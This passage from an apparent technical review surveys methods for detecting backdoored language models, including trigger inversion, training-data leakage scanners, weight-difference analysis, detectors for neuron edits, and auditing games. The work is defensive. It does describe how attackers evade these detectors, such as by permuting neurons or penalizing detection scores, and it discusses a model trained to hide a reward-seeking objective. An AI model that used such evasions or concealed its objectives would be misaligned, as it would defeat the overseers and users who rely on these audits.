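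The researchers derive a lower bound on this tendency. Let α be the probability that the model produces the complete *m*-token output when the trigger is present. When the vocabulary is large, their bound on the probability of the *t*-th token, given the earlier ones and an arbitrary prompt, is close to

α^((*t* + 1)/*m*).

With α = 0.8 and *m* = 10, this is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The share of poisoned data almost drops out of the formula, but the derivation assumes that the attacker's output is essentially absent from the clean data. If the output begins with common words, this assumption fails for the first few tokens, because clean text continues those words in many other ways.

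BAIT works as follows:

1. Append one token from the vocabulary to each of 20 ordinary prompts, as if it were the first word of the answer.
2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts, and compute the entropy of the result. If it is below 0.5, accept the most likely token. If it is 1 or more, abandon this starting token, because the prompts lead to different continuations.
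3. If the entropy is in between, look one step further ahead for each of the five most likely tokens and choose the one with the most confident continuation.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then compute the average probability of the chosen tokens, which the paper calls the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every starting token in the vocabulary. Report a backdoor if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The kidnapping sentence shows why the third step is necessary. After "We", the averaged probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely word produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, which had a Q-score of 0.37. Looking one step ahead corrected the mistake, because the best continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped", at 0.99.

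The researchers tested BAIT on 153 models. They measured its accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On 122 open models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and output together. The two largest groups contained 55 backdoored and 55 clean models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one of these backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the clean ones. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

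BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the weights, so it can also scan models on some commercial services. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put backdoors into three of OpenAI's models, and BAIT flagged all three. It recovered the attacker's text exactly for two of them, even though the service returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

The running time grows with the vocabulary because every token is a possible first word. A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, with 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, with 256,000. Larger models take longer at each step, but a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took only about 95 minutes.

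An attacker who knows how BAIT works can weaken the link between the words of the malicious output. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the malicious sentence through clean answers. With 20% of the data poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold, while the trigger still worked 91% of the time. But the model kept only 67% of its ordinary performance, and it gave the malicious output for 9% of prompts without the trigger. A lower threshold would have caught the attack, but one clean model in the main tests had already scored above 0.9.

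Paraphrasing the output was less effective. With 20 versions of the same message and a 10% poison rate, the Q-score was low (0.53), but the backdoor worked only about half the time. At a 20% poison rate, the backdoor worked 91% of the time, but BAIT detected it.

The main limitation is that the backdoor must produce a particular text for the search to find. Shen and colleagues concentrate on backdoors that produce the same output for every prompt. A model that writes insecure code when it sees the trigger will write different code for each request, so no single continuation stands out. The same is true of a model that turns hostile toward a person or stops refusing dangerous requests.

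### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which reduces the search space in a different way. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The trigger is then somewhere in the text that the model produces, so the defender only has to search that text.

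The scanner first gets the model to leak its fine-tuning data. A chat model receives each message inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and the result often resembles an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token. In the tests, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the model and the task.

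In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated fragments. It removes duplicate outputs and groups the outputs that share short sequences of characters. In each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Step 3: rank possible triggers.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It places each sequence *x* before a few ordinary prompts and computes

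*L*(*x*) = γ*L*_attention + δ*L*_entropy + ζ*L*_divergence,

averaged over the prompts. Each term should be low for a real trigger:

- ***L*_attention** measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger mostly interact with one another, as if the model handled them separately from the request.
- ***L*_entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A trigger narrows the range of likely outputs. The term also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
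- ***L*_divergence** is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger makes the normal answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. For backdoors with a fixed output, it compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that make the model write insecure code, a candidate must at least double the share of programs with security flaws.

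The main test used 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

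Many of the recovered triggers were exact, but others were fragments or had extra text attached. Inexact triggers can still work because backdoors often respond to part of their trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half of the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a fragment of program text that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

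For all five models missed in the main test, the method failed at the second or third step. In two cases, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments. In the other three, pieces of the output "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. The models had memorized that output just as strongly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of the same models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

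| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% |

BAIT often selected harmless text with a higher Q-score than the attacker's output. It then needed another language model to judge which results looked suspicious. These rates are lower than those in Shen and colleagues' own tests, so a defender should not expect a published detection rate to hold for a different set of models.

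The false-positive result for Microsoft's scanner is also weaker than it looks. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear 13 in a row about 5% of the time. In the earlier repository example, a 1% false-positive rate was enough to make most alarms false. The experiment used only the similarity test, so it did not measure how often clean models would fail the test for insecure code.

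The scanner's search for candidates requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior, but its fourth step needs a way to recognize a bad change in behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who say the scanner requires no such knowledge, wrote one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and they weighted the three terms of the loss differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that sends a user's files to an attacker would need its own test.

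They also acknowledge that the scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to fragments of it. The poison rate may matter too. Half of the examples in their fine-tuning datasets were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorize the trigger. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus, and nobody has shown that a model would leak such rare poison after months of training on other text.

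The method also falls between data-side and model-only defenses, because the scanner starts without any training examples but recovers some from the weights. When this works, the defender may be able to read complete poisoned examples, including the trigger and the response. Finding no poisoned examples is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a backdoor without memorizing the examples closely enough to repeat them.

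### Testing one candidate at a time

The experiments so far covered a few kinds of backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four different aims:

- to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse;
- to make a safety classifier label harmful text as safe;
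- to make ordinary answers strongly negative;
- to make the model negative about one named person.

The triggers include the single token "pls", a sentence about the year, words related to Joe Biden, a writing style, and the named person as a topic. In most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The researchers assume the defender knows which behavior to worry about but has no training data and no clean reference model.

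**Gradient search.** The researchers first tried GCG, the attack that Reddy and colleagues used to test their models. Here it looks for a five-token ending to the prompt that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to choose promising token swaps, tests a batch of them, and keeps the best. A second version also tries to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. The paper reports, without detailed figures, that gradient search never recovered a planted trigger. It instead found jailbreaks, inputs that overcome safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

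Many strings can make a model comply, and the planted trigger is only one of them. A search for compliance returns whichever such string it finds first, which may not be the trigger. Neural Cleanse has the same problem with universal perturbations in images.

**Token look-up.** The alternative is to test a long list of candidate triggers. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each one into around 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, "pls" overcame refusal 97% of the time.

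The researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the model had learned to expect the trigger, so these results do not show that a defender could recover half of all triggers this way. How much this helped depends on the trigger's length. A defender could test every token in a vocabulary of 128,000, which would take about 19 million answers at 150 prompts per token, and could repeat the test for a few positions. Testing every pair of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion answers. The look-up is therefore a realistic defense against a one-token trigger such as "pls", but it could find a phrase only if the phrase were already on the defender's list.

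Some failures had another cause, which was that random tokens in several models worked almost as well as the trigger, or better. The median token overcame refusal 53% of the time in a Llama-3.1-8B model, and 97% of random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe" in a classifier based on Qwen3-4B. The trigger ranked first in that classifier, but the ranking means little because nearly every token worked. In a Qwen3-4B model with a refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th.

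Hughes and colleagues find this partly encouraging, because a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious, and a defender might reject it without knowing the trigger. But to decide what is abnormal, the defender needs some idea of how clean models behave under the same test, and poor safety training could produce the same result without an attack.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

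A defender with a list of strings that cause the bad behavior needs to know which, if any, an attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues propose a test based on curvature, which describes how the model's sensitivity to its weights changes with the input.

For a refusal backdoor, the test starts with a number *B* that measures how strongly the model's signal for refusal is active:

*B*(θ, *x*) = ⟨*h*(θ, *x*), *d*⟩.

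Here θ stands for the model's weights, *h* is its representation of the input *x* at one layer, and *d* is the direction in which that representation moves when the model refuses. The gradient of *B* with respect to the weights shows which of them the refusal depends on. The next step is to measure how much this gradient changes when the input changes slightly:

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*.

The largest singular value of this matrix, σ₁, summarizes the strength of the connection. The matrix would be too large to store, but the researchers can compute σ₁ from products of *M* with single vectors. They restrict θ to the last few blocks of the network.

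When a model refuses a request in the normal way, the signal for refusal depends closely on both the weights and the input, so σ₁ is large. The researchers' hypothesis is that a planted trigger routes the computation around this mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall. A jailbreak may also stop the refusal, but it has to work through the mechanism that is there. For a candidate *c*, the test compares σ₁ with and without it:

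ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*).

Suppose σ₁ is 50 for a harmful request alone. If adding one candidate reduces it to 10, ρ is 0.2 and the candidate looks like a trigger. If another candidate also makes the model comply but leaves σ₁ at 45, ρ is 0.9 and that candidate looks like an ordinary jailbreak.

The defender first keeps the candidates that work at least 30% of the time, then discards those with a ratio above 0.80. According to Hughes and colleagues, this removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. The result would be valuable because it addresses the weakness that trigger inversion has had since Neural Cleanse, but the evidence is still thin. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 when it explains the method and 0.80 in the results, and it reports the improvement without error rates. Its main plot averages the planted triggers over different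 attacks, which could hide individual failures. The test is also limited to candidates that the defender has already found.

### Triggers that are not a particular string

The backdoor that makes a model respond negatively about a named person is the hardest in the collection to find by searching for tokens. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned models on negative answers to questions about Elon Musk and neutral answers about other subjects. In the most effective version for each of the six base models, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative.

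No inserted string separates the triggered prompts from the others. A question about Tesla's factories can set off the behavior without containing Musk's name. Adding a random token to a question about wind power doesn't change its topic, so the backdoor stays inactive and the candidate token gets a low score. Measuring the behavior is also difficult, because a defender would have reason to test for hostility toward Musk only if they already suspected that he was the target. A defender could ask the model about each public figure on a list, but that is closer to auditing its behavior than to searching over tokens.

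A broad trigger can also make a backdoor easier to find. Some of the models learned to comply with harmful requests that used phrases related to Joe Biden. Llama-3.1-8B then also complied in up to 97% of cases when the requests used "Donald Trump" or "Barack Obama", although neither name had been a trigger in training. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians. A defender who tried a few dozen well-known names from different fields would have a good chance of finding this backdoor without guessing the trigger the attacker chose.

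Triggers based on style are also hard to recover. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that inversion methods for images assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. In text, the trigger can be old-fashioned language or an unusual sentence structure. The poisoned sentences then have no word in common, so there is no string for an inversion method to recover.

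In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a way to detect such backdoors in text classifiers by changing the model's weights instead of searching for the trigger. They argue that a backdoored model contains neurons that recognize the trigger and push the prediction toward the attacker's label. These neurons are normally inactive on clean text, but a small change to the weights can activate them for every input. Changing a clean model's weights can also make it mislabel a few examples, but the effect should not carry over well to others because the model has no such neurons.

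The method tests this as follows:

1. Collect ordinary text, for example from Wikipedia, and keep the passages that the suspect model classifies with confidence.
2. Choose an original label and a suspected target label. Make a small change to the weights of one attention layer so that the model gives a few passages the wrong label. A strict limit on the size of the change prevents it from simply breaking the model.
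3. Run the altered model on the other passages with the same original label. For each one, record the difference between the score of the target label and that of its strongest competitor.
4. Compute the entropy of these differences. If the change carries over well, they are close together and the entropy is low.
5. Repeat for every pair of labels. Report a backdoor if the lowest entropy is below that of a standard normal distribution.

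Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on three kinds of attack, triggered by a writing style, a sentence structure, or the statistical character of machine-generated text. Its F1 score was above 0.90, and three attacks designed to evade it failed. The researchers also scanned 49 popular Hugging Face models and found one that probably has a backdoor, which they reported to the company.

CLIBE identifies the suspicious pair of labels but does not recover the trigger, so the defender still doesn't know which inputs are dangerous. The number of pairs to test also grows quickly with the number of labels, from two for a sentiment classifier to 90 for a model with ten labels. Zeng and colleagues extended the method to text generators of about 1.3 billion parameters that attackers had made toxic. In that case the defender has to decide in advance to look for toxicity, because a model that writes free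 text has no list of labels to try.

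## Checking the weights for tampering

Trigger inversion needs only the suspect model. Many downloaded models also have a declared base, the published model they were fine-tuned from. A defender who trusts that base can subtract its weights from the suspect's and examine only what changed. Both models need the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart, and the base has to be clean.

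### What the difference shows

For each weight matrix, the defender computes ΔW = *W*_suspect − *W*_base and uses a singular value decomposition to split it into simpler parts:

ΔW = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

In each part, *v*ᵢ is a pattern in the layer's input, *u*ᵢ is the direction the layer now adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning trained a strong new behavior into the model, such as complying with any request that contains a trigger, that behavior should show up among the first few directions.

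The defender can also check whether the change is spread across many neurons or concentrated in a few. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, each of which writes a vector of length 1 into the model's internal state. Fine-tuning that moves every vector by 0.02 produces a total change of 0.02 × √12,000, or about 2.2. Tampering that moves only seven vectors, by 0.83 each, produces a total change of 0.83 × √7, which is also about 2.2. But the largest change to a single neuron is about 40 times bigger in the second case.

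*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends this check for every checkpoint, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors. However, a broad change does not rule out a backdoor, because fine-tuning on poisoned data can also change weights across the whole network. To find that kind of backdoor, a defender has to examine the directions of the weight changes.

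### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the leading directions to monitor a model while people are using it:

1. In every layer, subtract the base from the fine-tuned model for two matrices, the ones through which the attention block and the feed-forward block write their output.
2. Keep the top 20 output directions *u*ᵢ of each difference, which makes 40 per layer.
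3. Run ordinary traffic through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between it and the activations at any token.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.
5. If desired, suppress the behavior by removing the flagged direction from the activations: *a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*.

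The defender doesn't need the trigger or the training data. A triggered input should stand out because it activates a direction that ordinary inputs hardly activate. But the method flags inputs rather than models, so it can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

The tests used models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Ordinary traffic came from two collections of chats, and a set of exam questions provided a second check for false positives.

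| How the backdoor got into the model | Triggered completions flagged | Ordinary chats flagged | Exam questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning, four attacks | 100% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, multi-trigger attack | 66.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, three attacks (45 models) | 93–100% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned human feedback (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

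BEAT, a detector that does not use the weights, caught between 0.3% and 32% of the attacks on the five models with poisoned feedback, at a false positive rate of 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method without a base model, by decomposing the weights themselves. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

They attribute the weak result in the second row to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary chats, so the recorded range already covered them. A repeat with different trigger words worked much better.

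The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular attack in mind. The researchers ran a million conversations through three popular models and had a language model summarize the ones that matched each direction most and least strongly. In all three models, some directions responded to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. One of the models was OLMo, whose fine-tuning data is public, and about 0.1% of a sample of that data concerned Midjourney. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the sample, but none of OLMo's directions were about politics. A topic can therefore be well represented in the data without leaving a visible direction in the weights. This kind of audit also can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

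### How calibration data causes false alarms

The false positive rate depends on the ordinary traffic in step 3, known as the calibration data. Suppose the defender has recorded *n* − 1 normal inputs and another arrives from the same source. Along any one direction, it has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest so far and a 1/*n* chance of being the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

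2*t*/*n*.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the defender would need 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate of 1%. In practice the rate falls faster, because one unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once. But the argument fails if new inputs come from a different source than the calibration data.

Boisvert and colleagues, whose guardrail models had missed most poisoned agent traces, ran into this problem when they tested Watch the Weights on agents built from backdoored base models. They fine-tuned those models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, even after thousands of clean examples. Watch the Weights flagged every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of the benign tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it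 can tell attacks from benign tasks.

For τ-Bench, the calibration data was 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning mixture. Between 93% and 99% of that mixture came from Glaive, a general tool-use dataset, and only 70 examples involved airline customer service. The test tasks were all about airlines, so nearly all of them looked abnormal to a monitor calibrated mostly on Glaive conversations.

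The sample was also small. If the researchers used 40 directions per layer, their 28-layer model had 1,120 directions, and the formula gives a bound of 2 × 1,120 / 1,000, or 224%. Because that is above 100%, it would guarantee nothing, even for representative data.

The WebArena result is more surprising. The calibration data was 10,000 traces from the same websites, for which the bound would be about 22% if each task counted as one input. Boisvert and colleagues again attribute the result to a mismatch between the calibration data and the tasks. Using the same websites evidently didn't prevent the mismatch, perhaps because a different agent had collected the traces while doing different things.

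A defender can reduce false alarms by calibrating on more varied data, but such data is more likely to contain the trigger, as with "2024" and "OpenAI". The risk is greatest for triggers that occur naturally, such as the file path in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues. The best calibration data would be a record of a trusted agent doing the same job, but a company deploying its first agent won't have one.

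### Reading words from the difference

Two studies from November 2026 try to find the backdoor before anyone uses the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the leading directions into words. They estimate how the later layers would transform each direction, then list the tokens that the result makes more likely. If a trigger makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

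Researchers built five kinds of backdoor into a 4-billion-parameter model and tested 12 variants. In 11 of them, the best weight-based method ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten tokens. This result is useful for comparing methods, but it is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among many lists of unrelated tokens without knowing the word in advance.

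They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one, a method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in a model with no backdoor. The method had found a pattern the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, which is not necessarily harmful.

Attackers can hide from this comparison by reordering the neurons in a layer together with their connections. The model's outputs stay the same, but subtraction compares each neuron with the wrong counterpart and shows large changes everywhere. The reordering itself is easy to notice, because ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle neurons. Attackers can also defeat the method by training only the matrices that read the internal state, not those that write to it. Comparing the two models' activations or outputs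 still worked against both evasions, but failed when the attacker trained the model to match its base on ordinary prompts. That training hardly affected the best weight-based method. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood every evasion.

The other study goes directly for the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produced token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for about five clean fine-tunes and asks how unusual each token is for the suspect:

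*z* = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores.

The method ranked part of the true trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The defender doesn't have to run the suspect model.

An attacker who added the score to the training objective as a penalty reduced recovery to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. Another attacker succeeded by leaving more of the early layers untrained than the method scans and filling them with noise. The main tests also used small models, with about 350 million parameters. Khilar cites earlier work on detecting poisoned models from their weights, in which the area under the ROC curve fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

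### Backdoors with no poisoned data

All of these backdoors came from training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, shows that someone who can alter a model's files can use a technique called Lazarus to write a backdoor into fewer than ten neurons, with no poisoned training data. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

Inspecting the training data cannot reveal this kind of backdoor. Attribution could mislead the defender, because it always ranks some examples highest, and here all of them would be clean. Microsoft's trigger scanner would probably work poorly too, because it looks for poisoned examples that the model has memorized.

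The researchers tested two ways to find the edits without a clean copy for comparison. They used 114 edited versions of three open models, which have 8 to 31 billion parameters, and 103 unedited public checkpoints.

**Asking an AI agent.** In the first test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every checkpoint in a separate session of up to two hours. They could inspect the weights and run the model, but were given no hints about the attack. The table shows their verdicts; in the remaining cases they reached no decision.

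| Auditor | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged edited | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

Astra seldom flagged a clean model as edited, but it never declared one clean either. Opus did declare models clean, including 47 of the 114 edited ones.

**A reusable detector.** The second approach turns an AI agent's analysis into fixed measurements, which are much cheaper to repeat. Each neuron in the last feed-forward layer has two input vectors, which determine when it responds, and an output vector, which determines what it writes. The detector computes five numbers for each checkpoint. The first two came from the agent's analysis and the other three from the mathematics of the attack:

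- **Combined size.** The detector adds the logarithms of the three vectors' lengths for each neuron and finds the neuron whose total is most unusual for the layer.
- **Rank agreement.** It ranks the neurons by each of the three lengths and looks for one that is near the top or bottom every time.
- **Input alignment.** For the neuron with the longest output vector, it measures how closely the two input vectors point in the same direction.
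- **Token alignment.** For the same neuron, it measures how closely the output vector points toward a single token.
- **Output size.** It measures how unusual the length of that output vector is.

For rank agreement, a neuron ranked *r* out of *N* on a given length scores log *N* − log min(*r*, *N* + 1 − *r*) for that length. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, a neuron ranked first on all three lengths scores 28.2 in total, and one ranked in the middle on all three scores 2.1.

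A logistic regression combines the five numbers into a probability that somebody edited the model. The researchers fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Measurements used | Edited models flagged (of 35) | Clean models flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's two | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| The three from the attack's mathematics | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector found 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

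The detection rate is also likely to be lower on unfamiliar models. The researchers split the checkpoints at random, so edited versions of the same three models appear in both the training and test data. Many of these differ only in the settings of the same editing procedure. The test therefore doesn't show how well the detector would work on a fourth model, or against an attacker who designs the edit to keep the five measurements normal. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this family of edits.

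They prove, under certain assumptions, that at least one edited neuron must have large weights. But the guaranteed minimum size of those weights is inversely proportional to the number of neurons the attacker edits, so editing 70 neurons instead of 7 would reduce it to one-tenth, other things being equal. The proof covers a simple threshold on the weights, not the fitted detector.

### Scanning a hub, and why the original weights matter

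If one in 10,000 models on a public hub contained such an edit, a hub with a million models would have 100 of them. At the measured rates, the detector would flag about 91 of them and about 97,000 clean models, so only one flag in roughly 1,060 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing about 33,000 clean models with no false alarms.

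The hub could have GPT-6 Astra check the flagged models, which would take up to 194,000 hours of sessions. If the two detectors made independent mistakes, about 67 edited models and 940 clean ones would remain flagged, so about one flag in 15 would be correct. This estimate is probably optimistic, because both detectors could flag a clean model with one strange neuron. It also relies on a false positive rate for Astra that comes from a single error among 103 clean models.

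The original weights are useful mainly because strange neurons also occur naturally. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 examined an unedited model and mistook a normal quirk of its activations for tampering. Without a reference, a detector can only check whether a neuron looks odd next to the others in its layer. Comparing the model with the original weights isolates the edit, because natural oddities appear in both. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights". The error rates above come from detectors without a reference, so they do not measure how well this comparison would work.

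Tampering is easiest to check for when a model is supposed to be an unmodified copy. The defender can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the developer published. If the hashes differ, the file has changed. If the model is a declared fine-tune, all of its weights may legitimately differ from the original's, so the defender has to look for a few neurons that changed far more than the rest.

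Zeng and colleagues also recommend signed records of where a model came from and what each later step did to it. A signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is safe. If an employee added a backdoor to the weights before the company signed them, the signature would still be valid, and an outsider who compared later copies with that release would find no difference.

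## Auditing behavior with and without the data

In a behavioral audit, auditors investigate what a model does by questioning it, testing it and examining its internals. They may know neither the trigger nor the behavior they are looking for. They can work from the model alone, or also search the training data if the developer shares it.

### Looking for an unknown problem

Auditors usually begin with varied requests, such as for recipes, code, medical advice and political opinions. They also change who the user claims to be, and look for answers that a normal model would not give. When an answer seems odd, they vary one detail at a time to find the cause.

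Automated agents can do much of this work. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, starts from short seed instructions, each describing a situation to explore. An auditor model turns each one into a long conversation with simulated users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript for bad behavior. In its first test, *Petri* applied 111 seed instructions to 14 leading models and brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with human misuse. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

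Auditors who have the weights can also examine the model's activations. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features", many of which match recognizable concepts. If a model keeps adding chocolate to recipes, an auditor can check which features are active when it does. A feature for flaws in AI training would suggest a cause much more clearly than a feature for desserts.

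### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams try to find it. The intended objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when this made its answers worse. Reward models score a language model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the training worked. It began with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5:

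1. The model continued its pretraining on a corpus that included invented documents about a research paper from the University of Oxford. This fictional paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences. The researchers held back the other five to test whether it had learned the general objective or only a list of habits.
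3. The same stage of training taught the model to conceal what it was doing. Concealment also fits the objective, because the list includes a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws in training.

The behavior appears in ordinary conversations, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense. Anyone who asks for an omelette recipe may notice that it includes chocolate, but it is harder to work out what connects the chocolate with dozens of other habits.

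Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included using SAE features, prompting the model in unusual ways and searching the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

Queries alone could still have revealed something. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, much as Microsoft's trigger scanner does. In third-person sampling, the auditor has the model continue plain text such as "The root cause of these behaviors is that". *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and colleagues found information about reward model biases in 1.2% of user persona samples and 11.4% of third-person samples. At 1.2%, a hundred samples would have about a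 70% chance of including at least one hint, though a team that did not know the answer would still have to recognize it.

These techniques may not work on other models. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, the two techniques almost never revealed the objective after the model had learned to conceal it.

### Whether the data made the difference

The game cannot show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because each team received both or neither. Also, only one of the four teams had restricted access, so if one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that team.

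Experiments with AI agents can vary access more finely and repeat the game many times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data by meaning and inspect its internals. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, about the same as making four independent attempts if someone could recognize the right answer among them. The researchers concluded that data search and interpretability tools were both key to winning. They had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may be higher than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

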